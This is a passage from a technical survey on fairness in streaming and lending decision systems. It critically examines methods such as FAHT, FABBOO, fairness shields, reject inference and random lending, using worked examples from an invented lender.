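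Swapping labels makes most sense when they record somebody's biased judgement, such as a loan officer's approvals, because the swap may then undo part of the bias. Repayment labels record what actually happened, so a lender that swaps them is training its model on 96 false records a month.

### A tree that considers both gains

A model trained on corrected data can still treat the groups differently, because the learning method can also introduce a gap. Zhang and Ntoutsi therefore changed the learning method. Their Fairness-Aware Hoeffding Tree (FAHT) modifies the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as cases arrive.

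A Hoeffding tree starts as a single leaf. It does not store past cases, only counts of how often each feature value occurs with each label. From these it computes every feature's information gain, meaning how much a split on that feature would reduce uncertainty about the label. Splitting too early risks choosing the wrong feature, so the tree waits until the best feature leads the second best by more than

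ε = √( R² × ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here n is the number of cases that have reached the leaf, R is the range of the gain, and δ is the permitted chance of error. With R = 1 and δ = 0.001, a lead of 0.05 is enough to split the leaf after about 1,380 cases, or six weeks of the lender's applications. If two features are nearly tied, the tree splits anyway once ε falls below a preset limit. The bound applies to averages of independent observations, and information gain is not such an average, so the bound is closer to a rule of thumb than a guarantee.

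FAHT adds a second quantity, the fairness gain of a split:

fairness gain = |gap before| − Σ (share of cases in the branch) × |gap in the branch|

It then ranks features by information gain × fairness gain, or by information gain alone if the fairness gain is exactly 0. Zhang and Ntoutsi preferred multiplying to adding because the two gains may differ in scale, and one could dominate a sum. Multiplying also penalises splits with a negative fairness gain.

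If the tree in the earlier job tenure example learns from the lender's past decisions, the gap is 0.20 overall and 0.05 among both people with at least two years in the job and those with less. The fairness gain is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, the information gain is about 0.21, and their product is 0.03.

This split would make the tree's decisions less equal. Before the split, the single leaf contains 420 acceptances and 580 refusals, so a tree that follows the majority refuses everybody and has a parity gap of 0. After the split, most recorded decisions are acceptances in the long-tenure branch and refusals in the other. The tree therefore accepts everyone with two years or more in the job, which is 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and the parity gap rises to 0.30. Fairness gain measures gaps inside the branches, so a feature can score well by explaining the difference between groups, whether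 or not the tree's decisions become more equal. If a feature separated the groups completely, each branch would contain only one group and there would be no gap to measure.

The exception for a fairness gain of 0 also produces odd rankings. A feature with an information gain of 0.05 and no effect on the gap scores 0.05, so it ranks above job tenure, which scores 0.03 even though it has a higher information gain and narrows the gap. Fairness gains of exactly 0 should be rare in real data.

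### Who gained from FAHT

These are flaws in the criterion, but a full tree has many splits, so only a test can show what the criterion does in practice. Zhang and Ntoutsi compared FAHT with a plain Hoeffding tree on two sets of US census records, Adult (about 49,000 people) and Census (about 299,000). The trees predicted who had an income above $50,000. The gap is the men's rate of positive predictions minus the women's.

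| | Adult, accuracy | Adult, parity gap | Census, accuracy | Census, parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tree | 83.91% | 22.59% | 95.06% | 6.84% |
| FAHT | 81.83% | 16.29% | 94.28% | 3.20% |

The paper gives the relative loss of accuracy on Census as 8.20%, but its own figures give 0.82%. Even so, the loss is larger than it looks, because a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be 93.8% accurate. The plain tree beat that baseline by 1.3 percentage points, while FAHT beat it by only 0.5.

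A further table cross-tabulates the two trees' predictions for women, as evidence that FAHT helped them. It does not make clear which tree is in the rows and which in the columns, but on either reading FAHT gave fewer women a positive prediction on one of the two data sets. The follow-up by Zhang and Zhao settles which one. Its counts agree with each other only if the columns belong to FAHT, and that makes it Census. Adding the parity gap to the women's rate gives the men's:

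| Positive predictions | Plain tree | FAHT |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 837 (5.2%) | 1,050 (6.5%) |
| Adult, men | 27.8% | 22.8% |
| Census, women | 1,787 (1.1%) | 1,388 (0.9%) |
| Census, men | 8.0% | 4.1% |

On Adult, women gained 1.3 percentage points and men lost 5. On Census, both groups lost, and the gap narrowed because men lost more. The paper's test found a highly significant difference between the trees on both data sets, but such a test can't show which tree favours women.

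Zhang and Zhao replaced the product with information gain × e^(γ × fairness gain), which has no jump at 0. The algorithm raises γ when drift has hurt fairness more than accuracy, and lowers it when drift has hurt accuracy more. When a branch starts to perform worse, the tree grows an alternative and may later switch to it. They also stopped weighting the fairness gain by branch share, so small branches count as much as large ones. This puts features with many values at a disadvantage. For example, ten branches with a gap of 0.05 each now add up to 0.50, although the average gap is 0.05.

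On the Census data, sorted by race to imitate drift, the new tree had a parity gap of 0.88% and an accuracy of 95.03%, compared with 6.61% and 93.11% for a plain tree. The plain tree was less accurate than predicting a low income for everybody. The new tree gave 1,501 women a positive prediction, more than FAHT's 1,383 in the same test but fewer than the plain tree's 1,782.

### Moving one group's threshold

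FABBOO, which Iosifidis and colleagues published in full in 2021, acts on both training and decisions. It is an ensemble of 20 trees that learn in sequence, with each tree paying more attention to cases that the earlier ones got wrong. The ensemble processes one case at a time:

1. It computes a score for the new case. The threshold is 0.5 for group A and an adjustable θ for group B.
2. When the label arrives, it updates the cumulative parity gap.
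3. If the gap exceeds a tolerance, it computes group B's shortfall of acceptances with the formula given earlier.
4. It looks through a window of recent group B cases with positive labels, picks out those the model got wrong, and sorts them by score. If the shortfall is k, θ becomes the score of the kth case.
5. It trains the trees on the new case, with extra weight if the label is the rarer one.

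The extra weight matters when one class is scarce. If 5% of recent labels are positive, FABBOO divides the weight of a positive case by 1 + 0.05 − 0.95 = 0.10 and that of a negative case by 1.90, so a positive case counts 19 times as much as a negative one. Without such weighting, a model can refuse nearly everyone, as in the special loan example.

For the lender's first month, the shortfall is 400 × 0.50 − 120 = 80. Label swapping needed 48 swaps for the same month because it moves acceptances from group A to group B, which keeps the total at 420 loans, as in the earlier trade-off example. FABBOO leaves group A's acceptance rate at 50% and raises group B's to match, for a total of 500 loans. In general, the shortfall is gap × n_B, and the number of swaps is the shortfall multiplied by group A's share of applicants, which here is 80 × 0.60 = 48.

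The two numbers also count different things. The 48 swaps change training labels, and their effect on next month's model is uncertain. The 80 are actual loans, and at least 28 of them would default, because only 52 of the people refused in group B would repay.

Step 4 would also be difficult to apply if the lender switched FABBOO on after its first month, because the window would contain only those 52 misclassified good borrowers and there would be no 80th. FABBOO would then use the highest-scoring one, which moves the threshold as little as possible. In normal use it adjusts after every case, so the shortfall has less time to build up. A worse problem is that the window consists of refused applicants who would have repaid, and a real lender never learns who they are.

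### Nine data sets

Iosifidis and colleagues compared FABBOO with FAHT, label swapping and several other methods on eight real data sets and one artificial one. FABBOO had the smallest average cumulative parity gap, 0.007, against 0.063 for FAHT and 0.198 for label swapping. It also had the highest average balanced accuracy, 71.1%. Such averages can leave out a lot, as the results for three of the data sets show. Plain boosting is the method that FABBOO extends, and recall is the true-positive rate.

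| Data set and method | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Cumulative parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, plain boosting | 73.9% | 53.7% | 0.178 |
| Adult, FAHT | 73.1% | 52.5% | 0.168 |
| Adult, label swapping | 72.9% | 52.4% | 0.237 |
| Adult, FABBOO | 76.3% | 70.6% | 0.002 |
| Loan, plain boosting | 68.7% | 77.2% | 0.056 |
| Loan, FAHT | 65.6% | 66.5% | −0.003 |
| Loan, label swapping | 66.8% | 67.6% | 0.521 |
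| Loan, FABBOO | 66.9% | 73.4% | 0.032 |
| NYPD, plain boosting | 52.2% | 6.0% | 0.008 |
| NYPD, FAHT | 50.1% | 0.37% | −0.001 |
| NYPD, label swapping | 57.0% | 17.4% | 0.059 |
| NYPD, FABBOO | 62.1% | 51.0% | 0.0002 |

On Adult, FABBOO appears to have removed the gap and improved the predictions. The improvement in predictions comes from weighting the rarer class, since a version of FABBOO without this weighting had the same small gap but a balanced accuracy of 74.1%. The paper does not report plain accuracy, but the balanced accuracy, the recall and the share of positive cases imply that it fell from about 84% with plain boosting to about 79% with FABBOO.

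On NYPD, a set of New York police records, FAHT reached parity by making almost no positive predictions for anyone, and it found only 0.37% of the positive cases. A version of FABBOO that used only the latest chunk also had a small parity gap, but it predicted positive for almost everyone, with a recall of 99.88% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. Both would rank near the top if methods were compared on parity gap alone.

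The positive class in the NYPD data set is a felony, which is an undesirable prediction. The gap for plain boosting is positive, so it predicted felonies slightly more often for men. FABBOO treats women as the disadvantaged group and closes such a gap by lowering the threshold at which it predicts a felony for a woman, so an operator who copied this set-up would be correcting in the wrong direction. Another data set has the same problem, with default on a payment as the positive class.

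On Loan, label swapping produced a gap of 0.521, nine times that of plain boosting, which is hard to believe. Iosifidis and colleagues attribute such failures to the method correcting each chunk without regard to earlier ones. But if the gap had been small in every chunk, the cumulative gap would also have been small, unless the mix of applicants and the acceptance rate had swung wildly together. The method must therefore have failed within chunks too. If swapping works as intended, it should shrink a gap or reverse it, so a gap this large in the original direction suggests a fault in how the method ran. Iosifidis and Ntoutsi had reported in 2019 that swapping cut the gap on Adult to 4%, though with a different learner.

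FABBOO did not win everywhere, either. On Loan, FAHT came closer to parity, and plain boosting had a better balanced accuracy.

### Adding invented cases

Another way to help a model learn a rare class is to generate artificial examples of it, usually with SMOTE, which creates a new case between a rare case and one of its near neighbours. This can widen the gap between groups, because most of the rare positive cases may come from the favoured group. In the 2021 comparison, a streaming version of SMOTE had the best balanced accuracy on Adult (78.1%) but also the largest gap (0.324).

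Wang and colleagues, who proposed Fairness Bonded Utility, also designed Fair Sampling over Stream to avoid this. It keeps a window of recent cases and shortens it when a detector signals drift in accuracy or fairness. It then groups similar cases into clusters and drops the 20% that fit their clusters worst, because invented cases near the edge of a cluster could blur its boundary. Each cluster receives invented cases in proportion to its share of the rare class. The method keeps adding these cases and training on them until the window meets targets for class balance and parity.

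On three real data sets and an artificial one, the method came first in 12 of 16 comparisons. Under the Fairness Bonded Utility measure, 79% of its results were good or win-win, compared with 58% for FABBOO and 32% for FAHT. On the NYPD data, its balanced accuracy was 0.68 and its parity gap was 0.06. The 2021 paper had reported a much smaller gap of 0.0002 for FABBOO on data of the same name and size, but Wang and colleagues measured FABBOO's gap as 0.07.

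Their formula for the cumulative gap differs from the earlier one, which may explain part of that. It cannot explain why FAHT's recall is 0.37% in one paper and 28% in the other, when the recall figures for three other methods agree to within about a percentage point. Until somebody reruns the methods on the same data with the same settings, rankings from different papers mean little. *Continuous Fair SMOTE* (2025) belongs to the same family of methods.

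### How far the tests resemble a working lender

Most of these experiments do not use real streams. Six of FABBOO's nine data sets are ordinary collections of records that the researchers shuffled ten times. Shuffling removes any drift, so these tests show only that a method can learn one case at a time. Zhang and Zhao sorted their data by race, which does produce drift, but real applicants are unlikely to arrive one race at a time. Among FABBOO's nine, only Loan and NYPD are real data sets with a meaningful order, and each method has a single result on each of them, with no measure of how much that result might vary.

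The tests also assume that labels arrive immediately, but the lender waits a year for them. The lender could still use FABBOO to limit the parity gap, which can be measured without labels, but the window that determines the new threshold would be a year out of date.

The comparison between FABBOO and the other methods is also uneven. FABBOO sets a separate threshold for group B using the cumulative gap, the same measure reported in the tables. FAHT and label swapping have no such control. A lender could use FABBOO only if it were allowed to use group membership in its decisions, and it could then get much of the benefit by adding group thresholds to its existing model. A fair test would compare FABBOO with a model adjusted in that way.

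### Shields that overrule the classifier

Runtime shields, such as the fairness shields mentioned earlier, take this last idea further. A shield receives each applicant's group and the classifier's recommendation, then makes the final decision. The classifier can be of any kind, and the operator can keep updating it.

Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, require the gap to be within a tolerance after a fixed number of decisions, for every possible sequence of applicants. Earlier methods guarantee this only on average. Among the shields that meet the requirement, they look for the one with the lowest expected total penalty, where each overruled recommendation adds a penalty.

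They find it by working backwards. After the last decision, the remaining cost is 0 if the gap is within the tolerance and infinite if it is not. One decision earlier, the shield compares following the recommendation with overruling it, for each kind of applicant who might come next, and it repeats this step back to the first decision. Suppose the tolerance is 0.20 and the lender must meet it after ten decisions. After nine, it has accepted 3 of 5 people from group A and 1 of 4 from group B. If the tenth applicant is from group B, the shield can accept them, and the gap is 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.20. If the tenth is from group A, even a refusal leaves a gap of 3/6 − 1/4 = 0.25. The shield must therefore overrule some earlier recommendation to avoid reaching these counts. At the start, it can always find a way to meet the tolerance, because refusing everybody gives a gap of 0.

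The shield requires an estimate of how often each kind of applicant and recommendation will occur. A wrong estimate makes the shield overrule recommendations more often than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. For the parity gap, computation grows with up to the fourth power of the number of decisions, so planning for 1,000 decisions could take 160,000 times as much computation as planning for 50.

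For decisions that continue indefinitely, the operator can reuse the same shield in each period or compute a new one that takes past decisions into account. Cano Córdoba gives an example with a tolerance of 0.20 in which, after 1,000 decisions, the acceptance rate is 50% in one group and 35% in the other. A reused shield would keep the gap within 0.20 over the next 1,000 decisions. If the groups are the same size in both periods, a recomputed shield would allow any gap from −0.55 to 0.25 in the second period, because the average over both would still be within 0.20. Like a cumulative score, the recomputed shield lets a gap in one period offset a gap in another. Both versions lose their guarantee if too few people from one group apply in a period.

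These shields tend to do nothing for a long time and then intervene heavily near the limit. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, propose a gentler version, which intervenes at random and more often as the gap grows. If the classifier's recommendation would increase the gap, the shield reverses it with a probability that depends on the present gap g. One possible choice is

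1 − e^(−50g²)

This is 86% at a gap of 0.20, 39% at 0.10, 12% at 0.05 and 0 at parity. The classifier pulls the gap towards its own value and the shield pulls it towards 0, so it settles in between. For a classifier with a gap of d, that point is where

g = d − (1 + d) × (probability of reversal at g)

With the lender's d of 0.20, the gap settles at about 0.05. The lender would then accept about 44% of group A and 39% of group B.

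In the researchers' comparison, the older shields had to keep the gap within 0.15, while the new one also aimed for 0.075 in the long run. Each figure is an average over 18 combinations of data, protected attribute and training method:

| Shield | Gap at the end | Recommendations overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Older shield, reused each period | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Older shield, recomputed each period | 0.072 | 5.9 |

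The energy shield ended with the smallest gap, but the recomputed shield overruled a quarter as many recommendations and on average stayed well within its limit. An operator who only needs a gap below 0.15 would probably prefer the recomputed shield.

The energy shield does not take the strength of an application into account, so it makes many correct decisions wrong. For the lender, it would reverse about 37 acceptances in group A and 35 refusals in group B each month. It would pick them at random, so most of the 37 would have repaid and most of the 35 would default. The lender would make about 50 fewer correct decisions a month, and its accuracy would fall from 81.6% to about 76.4%. In the earlier trade-off example, better thresholds reached the same gap with a loss of only about 5 correct decisions. The 2024 shields could avoid some of these errors by setting a higher penalty for overruling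 a confident recommendation, but Cano and colleagues used the same penalty for every case in their experiments.

The short-term guarantee is also weak for a lender of this size. Suppose the lender wants at most a 5% risk, at any given time, that the gap lies outside ±0.10. If the gap settles at 0.05, the general formula guarantees this only after about 96,000 applications, or eight years. The real risk is probably much smaller. Cano and colleagues know the formula is loose, so they compute the risk exactly for the early period.

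Both the formula and the point where the gap settles assume the classifier's acceptance rates stay fixed. Cano and colleagues also consider a rate that changes over time, as it would with retraining, in a simpler setting where each decision favours one of two parties. No useful shield can then guarantee a particular long-run average, but a sufficiently strong one keeps the average within a range. In a simulation where the rate rose and fell in a regular wave, the average stayed close to its target. The comparison of shields on real data used classifiers that did not change.

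## Scoring when outcomes are known only for accepted people

A real lender never learns which of its refused applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Employers face it with the candidates they turn down, and courts face it with the defendants they keep in jail.

### What the records still show

In the first month, the invented lender refused 25% of the good applicants in group A and 32.5% of those in group B, but its records do not show this. Once that month's loans have ended, the records show that 90% of borrowers in each group repaid (270 of 300 in group A and 108 of 120 in group B), which makes the lender look even-handed.

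If the lender assumes nothing about the people it refused, anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid. Its records then allow the following values, each for group A minus group B:

| Score | True value | Values the records allow |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Precision gap | 0 | 0 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.075 | −0.53 to 0.72 |
| False-positive gap | 0.075 | −0.91 to 0.96 |
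| Difference in base rates | 0.20 | −0.52 to 0.68 |
| Difference in accuracy | −0.04 | −0.52 to 0.68 |

Only the parity and precision gaps are known exactly. Each of the other four could be positive or negative. Even under the plausible assumption that at most 70% of the refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the equal-opportunity gap could lie anywhere from −0.44 to 0.64.

Some conclusions hold whatever the refused applicants would have done. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the parity gap. They test whether any set of missing outcomes would make the current rule efficient, meaning that no other rule could improve one group's accuracy or the gap without worsening another of these measures. If no such set exists, they construct a single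 alternative rule that, whatever the missing outcomes are, is more accurate for both groups and has no larger gap.

Suppose, for example, that 30 borrowers in group A and 20 in group B have the same kind of record, and that 20 of those in group A and 12 of those in group B default. If the lender refuses everyone with that record, both acceptance rates fall by five percentage points, so the parity gap stays at 0.20. The lender makes a net 10 more correct decisions in group A and 4 more in group B, but it still does not learn its equal-opportunity gap.

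### A gap that is always zero

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap is always 0 when it is computed on accepted applicants alone. Among accepted people who would repay, the share accepted is 100% in every group, so the lender's gap is 270/270 − 108/108 = 0. The false-positive gap is 0 for the same reason.

They also examine differences in base rates and in accuracy. These differences need not be 0 when computed on accepted people, but a value of 0 does not mean that the groups are equal. For the lender, both equal the precision gap, which is 0, although the true differences are 0.20 in base rates and −0.04 in accuracy. An operator that loads only its loan book into a fairness tool could therefore get a perfect result on all of these measures.

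Updating the model can hide the problem. Suppose the lender tests a new model on borrowers the old one accepted, and the new model would accept 243 of the 270 good borrowers in group A and 81 of the 108 in group B. The equal-opportunity gap is 0.15 among people the old model accepted, but it could be quite different among all good applicants.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Lenders have long tried to estimate whether refused applicants would have repaid, a practice they call reject inference. In the simplest version, the lender trains a second model on its borrowers, predicts an outcome for everyone it refused, and computes the scores on all applicants.

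Valdrighi and colleagues work out how errors in the second model distort the result. For one group, let r be the share refused, ε the average prediction minus the average true label among the refused, and φ the group's base rate after filling in. Then

measured true-positive rate = true rate × (1 − rε/φ)

and the measured gap is the difference between the two groups' measured rates. Suppose the second model correctly predicts that 90 refused applicants in group A would have repaid, but finds only 36 in group B instead of 52. For group B, r is 0.70, ε is −16/280 and φ is 144/400, so the measured rate is 0.675 × 1.11 = 0.75. Group A's rate is also 0.75. Sixteen missing repayers among 580 refused applicants have hidden the whole gap.

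The same 16 errors raise the measured difference in base rates from 0.20 to 0.24, so errors that hide one gap can exaggerate another. At the extreme, if the second model predicts default for everyone refused, the result is again the automatic 0.

Valdrighi and colleagues also prove that the true gap stays within a tolerance if the measured gap and the difference between the groups in rε/φ each stay within roughly half of that tolerance. In the example, the difference in rε/φ is 0.11, so even a measured gap of 0 does not guarantee that the true gap is within 0.05. The lender could not know this, because calculating ε requires the missing outcomes.

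Filling in labels therefore assumes that the second model is right on average about people unlike those it learned from. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank that refused the applicants it thought most likely to default. The bank accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The study's author, who had co-written an earlier correction of the same data, argues that the records do not contain enough information to determine the error such a correction is meant to fix.

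*AI-BAAM* (2025) applied a scorecard built on approved applicants to 264 refused ones in Malaysia. The scorecard rated 256 of them high-risk and none low-risk. The study concludes that the refusals reflected genuine risk, but it had no repayment records for these applicants, so the result shows only that the scorecard agreed with the refusals.

Prati and de Faria give a more extreme example. In a stream of credit-card transactions, they hid most of the labels for transactions that a model had flagged as fraud and replaced the hidden labels with the model's raw scores. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, appeared to be 0.95 but was 0.01 when calculated with the true labels.

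Filling in labels costs the lender almost nothing, since the lender makes no extra loans. The ethical problem is that a refused person can count as a defaulter without having had the chance to repay, and the lender may then cite that label to justify the refusal.

### Weighting the people who got loans

Weighting uses only real outcomes. If the lender accepted 25 of 100 applicants with similar records and 15 of them repaid, it counts each borrower four times and estimates that 60 of the 100 would have repaid. In general, each borrower's weight is 1 divided by the chance of acceptance for an applicant with that record.

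This needs two assumptions. First, accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded features must be equally likely to repay, which fails if loan officers noticed something that isn't in the data. Second, every applicant must have had some chance of getting a loan, a condition called overlap. A fixed threshold violates overlap because no accepted borrower can represent the applicants below it.

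Real lending records can fall very far short of overlap. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications to the US lending platform LendingClub in 2012, which led to 53,367 loans. The credit score was below 660 in 46% of the applications and missing in another 6%. None of these applications, which make up more than half of the total, led to a loan, so weighting can't produce an estimate for these applicants. The accepted and refused files also record different things. For example, an accepted file may show a loan amount that staff had reduced, while a refused file shows the amount requested.

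A lender that updates its model often may have more overlap than one that doesn't. If the threshold was 0.6 last year and is 0.7 this year, the lender has outcomes for borrowers who scored between 0.6 and 0.7, whom it would now refuse. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore base the weights on the chance that at least one past version of the model would have accepted the applicant. This works only if people with the same record still repay at the same rate.

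They use the weights to estimate the second model's error among refused applicants and add a margin for uncertainty. As written, their proof gives only an upper limit on this error. A model that misses 16 repayers has a negative error, which an upper limit does not constrain, so the guarantee also needs a lower limit.

Weighting existing records requires no new loans, but the estimates can be very noisy. If the lender accepted only 3 of 300 similar applicants, each borrower counts as 100 applicants, and one default lowers the estimated number of repayers by 100. This may also be unfair to the refused applicants, who cannot contest a conclusion about them based on three other people's behavior.

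### Lending to some applicants by lot

The lender can create overlap by approving some people whom its model would refuse. Suppose it approves a random 10% of them each month, 30 in group A and 28 in group B, and about 9 and 5 repay. If the lender counts each of these repayers ten times, still as people the model refused, it recovers the true-positive rates of 75% and 67.5%. Without this weighting, the rates would appear to be 97% and 95%, and the gap about 0.014 instead of 0.075.

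About 44 of the 58 extra loans would default, raising the monthly total of bad loans from 42 to 86. If a bad loan loses 7/3 as much as a good one earns, the lottery reduces the lender's profit by almost a third. With one month of data, the estimate of the gap has a margin of error of about 0.2. With a year of data, the margin is still about 0.06, barely small enough to distinguish a gap of 0.075 from 0.

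Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show why the lottery must include everyone. They simulated a new bank using US credit scores from 300 to 820. The bank first lent to everyone above a chosen score, then trained a model on the results and used it to decide who got later loans. It needed 70% of its loans to be repaid. When the starting cut-off was 650 or higher, the rules the bank learned were essentially useless for making a profit, no matter how much data it had collected. Those rules still achieved parity, so a bank that tracked only the parity gap would not have noticed the problem.

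Their remedy does not treat all refused applicants alike. It accepts everyone whom the model considers good enough and gives everyone else a chance of

1/(1 + e^(−s))

where s is the model's internal score, negative for people below the line. The chance is nearly 50% just below the line, 27% at s = −1 and 5% at s = −3, but never 0. Likely repayers therefore never lose a loan by chance, and most of the experimental loans go to borderline applicants.

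In a simulation with the COMPAS records, rules of this kind soon made up for a slightly worse start and had smaller parity gaps than a fixed cut-off. Kilbertus and colleagues treated the recorded outcomes as the truth, although they acknowledge that selective labels probably affected those records too.

An alternative is to do all the random lending at the beginning. *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that first accepts everyone, which treats the groups equally by definition. The method then uses the outcomes to find rules whose false-positive gap is almost certainly within a limit, and chooses only among those. It assumes that applicants are independent draws from an unchanging population.

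A longer first phase allows a stricter limit but causes more mistakes. Over T applications, a first phase of about T^(2α) gives a limit that exceeds the target by about T^(−α), and the number of extra mistakes also grows like T^(2α). The operator can choose α between 1/4 and 1/2. For the lender's 12,000 applications a year, ignoring constants, α = 1/4 means the lender accepts about 110 people in the first phase and the limit exceeds the target by 0.10. With α = 1/3, it accepts about 520 people and the excess is 0.04. About 250 of those 520 would default, compared with 22 under the lender's usual rule. Bechavod and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off in general.

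Neither method accounts for a year's wait between a loan and its outcome. The lender would finish accepting 520 people in about two weeks and then have to choose a rule for the next year without knowing those loans' outcomes.

If the lender draws lots, two people with identical records can get different answers, and some loans go to people whom the lender expects to default. A default can damage their credit for years. The lender could reduce the harm by making these loans small and not reporting defaults on them. The potential harm is greater in criminal justice, where Kilbertus and colleagues consider it unethical to release defendants by a coin flip. A fixed threshold also harms people, because it refuses 142 good applicants a month. Nobody finds out who they are, and a model retrained on the resulting records may go on refusing people like them.

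### Which correction is more accurate

Prati and de Faria compared two methods, weighting and filling in labels, when a lottery reveals the outcomes of 10% of the cases that a model has flagged as bad. They measured recall, here the share of truly bad cases that the model flags. In 200 simulated streams, using only the known labels underestimated recall by 0.43 on average. Weighting reduced the error to 0.03 and filling in labels reduced it to about 0.01. The filled-in estimates also varied much less from run to run.

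The results differed on real transactions with simulated lotteries. Weighting came within 0.005 of the true recall for credit-card fraud, while filling in labels underestimated recall by 0.01 without delays and by 0.14 when labels also arrived late. On records of network attacks, filling in labels gave the right recall but underestimated the accuracy on harmless cases by 0.07.

The weights used the exact chance of being drawn, which a lender also knows if it runs the lottery itself. In a simulation where that chance depended on the true label, weights that ignored the dependence overestimated recall by 0.23. None of these tests compared groups. An error of the same size in both groups would largely cancel out in the gap between them, but the German and LendingClub records give no reason to expect equal errors.

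### Results from a simulated lender

Valdrighi and colleagues combined all three ideas in an algorithm called SELLF. It fills in missing labels with a model trained on weighted cases, accepts people with varying probabilities, and adds a penalty when accepted and refused applicants become too different. A second penalty applies when the measured gap exceeds half the tolerance.

In the simulated lending market, each person has a credit score from 1 to 10. Repaying a loan raises the score by one, defaulting lowers it by one, and being refused a loan leaves it unchanged. The starting scores and repayment rates come from US data on Black and white borrowers. A loan is profitable on average only if the chance of repayment exceeds 80%. The tolerance for the equal-opportunity gap is 0.05.

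| Method | True equal-opportunity gap | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which seeks profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| POCAR, a fairness method | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| POCAR with every true label | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF with a cut-off | 0.05 | 1,326 |

Two other fairness methods without access to the true labels had gaps of 0.30 and 0.41. All three had to use the gap among accepted people, which is always 0, so they had nothing to correct. Their failure shows the effect of using a useless score, but not how SELLF compares with a method that has a sensible estimate of the gap.

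The rewards appear to include a starting balance of 1,000. If so, SELLF's profit was about 246, which is 61% less than the 625 earned by the method that sought only profit. Most of this difference seems to come from closing the gap, since POCAR earned even less than SELLF when it was given every true label. A method with that extra information should be able to do at least as well as SELLF, so POCAR's result is not an upper limit on performance.

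The version with a cut-off violates overlap because it refuses everyone whose chance of acceptance would be below 25%, but its gap stayed at about the tolerance. This result is encouraging for lenders that cannot lend to everyone, although it comes from a single simulated market with immediate outcomes and invented rules for how scores change. In the researchers' simulation of school admissions, which used the difference in base rates, no method got that difference below 0.05.

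SELLF also trained for 500,000 steps, which would take the invented lender more than 40 years. Valdrighi and colleagues recognise that learning from live decisions may not be feasible where the consequences are serious, and suggest adapting the method to historical records.

### Outcomes that are only late

Accepted borrowers eventually have an outcome, but the earliest outcomes may not be typical. Suppose borrowers can default at any time, while most who repay do so at the end of twelve months. After six months, the lender has seen roughly half the defaults, 15 in group A and 6 in group B. It has also seen 27 early repayments in group A but only 6 in group B, where fewer people have savings.

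Among the known outcomes, 27 of 42 borrowers in group A repaid (64%), as did 6 of 12 in group B (50%). The precision gap appears to be 0.14, although it will be 0 once every loan has ended. A monitor that always includes the latest outcomes could show this false gap every month.

Prati and de Faria's framework uses a label at a given time only if someone will ever supply it and its delay has passed. Refused applicants never get a label, and recent borrowers don't have one yet. Until a label arrives, the framework weights each possible outcome by its estimated probability. A borrower with an estimated 90% chance of repaying counts as 0.9 of a repayer and 0.1 of a defaulter, and the true label later replaces these fractions. If the lender used 90% for all its pending loans, the apparent precision would be about 86% in both groups, and the false gap would almost disappear.

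This works only if the probabilities are accurate. If the lender estimated them from the outcomes that had arrived by month six, it would assign 64% to group A and 50% to group B and reproduce the same false gap. Prati and de Faria likewise report that their correction is only partial when the delay depends on the label.

Late labels distort some scores more than others. In one of their simulated runs, the system confirmed positive cases after 60 steps and negative ones after 5, and recall appeared to be 0.859 instead of 0.711. They attribute the error to having too many negative cases among the known labels, but recall counts only positive cases, so that imbalance alone cannot change it. Over 200 runs of a similar test with the same kind of delay, the average error was only −0.003, and filling in the pending labels worsened it to 0.055. Precision, the only label-based score that a lender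 can compute from accepted borrowers, is much more vulnerable to late labels because it depends on both positive and negative cases.

The method also requires labels to arrive well before their cases leave the scoring window. A window of the lender's last 1,000 cases covers one month, but the labels take a year to arrive. Every loan would leave the window before its outcome was known, so the score would consist entirely of the model's own estimates. The framework therefore reports the share of each score that rests on confirmed labels, and does not present a score as a measurement if that share is 0.

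The lender could instead choose an outcome that it learns at the same time for everyone, such as whether a borrower defaults within six months. By that measure, 15 of 300 borrowers in group A and 6 of 120 in group B have defaulted, which is 5% of each group. The lender learns half a year sooner that the gap is 0, but it would miss any difference that appears only in later defaults.

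## How past decisions distort later training data

A lender that never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid cannot train its next model on those outcomes. This is one kind of feedback loop, in which a model's decisions change the data used to train it or its successor. Decisions can also change who applies, how borrowers fare and what their records show. Most evidence on feedback loops comes from mathematical models and simulations, many of them about police patrols. Much less comes from studies of systems in use.

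### Five places where a decision can feed back

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort loops by the part of the process that a decision changes:

| What the decision changes | Name of the loop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Sampling | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them |
| The person | Individual | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
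| The recorded features | Feature | Repaying a loan raises a credit score, and defaulting lowers it |
| The outcome | Outcome | A high interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |
| The training set | Model | A lender learns about repayment only from people it accepted |

All five can occur at once in lending. The fifth already appears in the invented lender's first month. Group B makes up 40% of applicants but only 120 of the 420 borrowers, so just 29% of the cases that will ever be labeled come from group B.

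Individual and feature loops are easy to confuse. A default lowers a borrower's credit score even if their finances are as sound as before, which is a feature loop. If the default also makes them lose the car they need for work, the loan has changed the person, which is an individual loop. Some people cause these loops deliberately. A student who studies for an admissions test may become better prepared for college or only better at the test, and the college sees the same higher score either way.

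A recession that raises defaults can look like a feedback loop in the lender's data, but it is not one, because the lender's decisions did not cause it.

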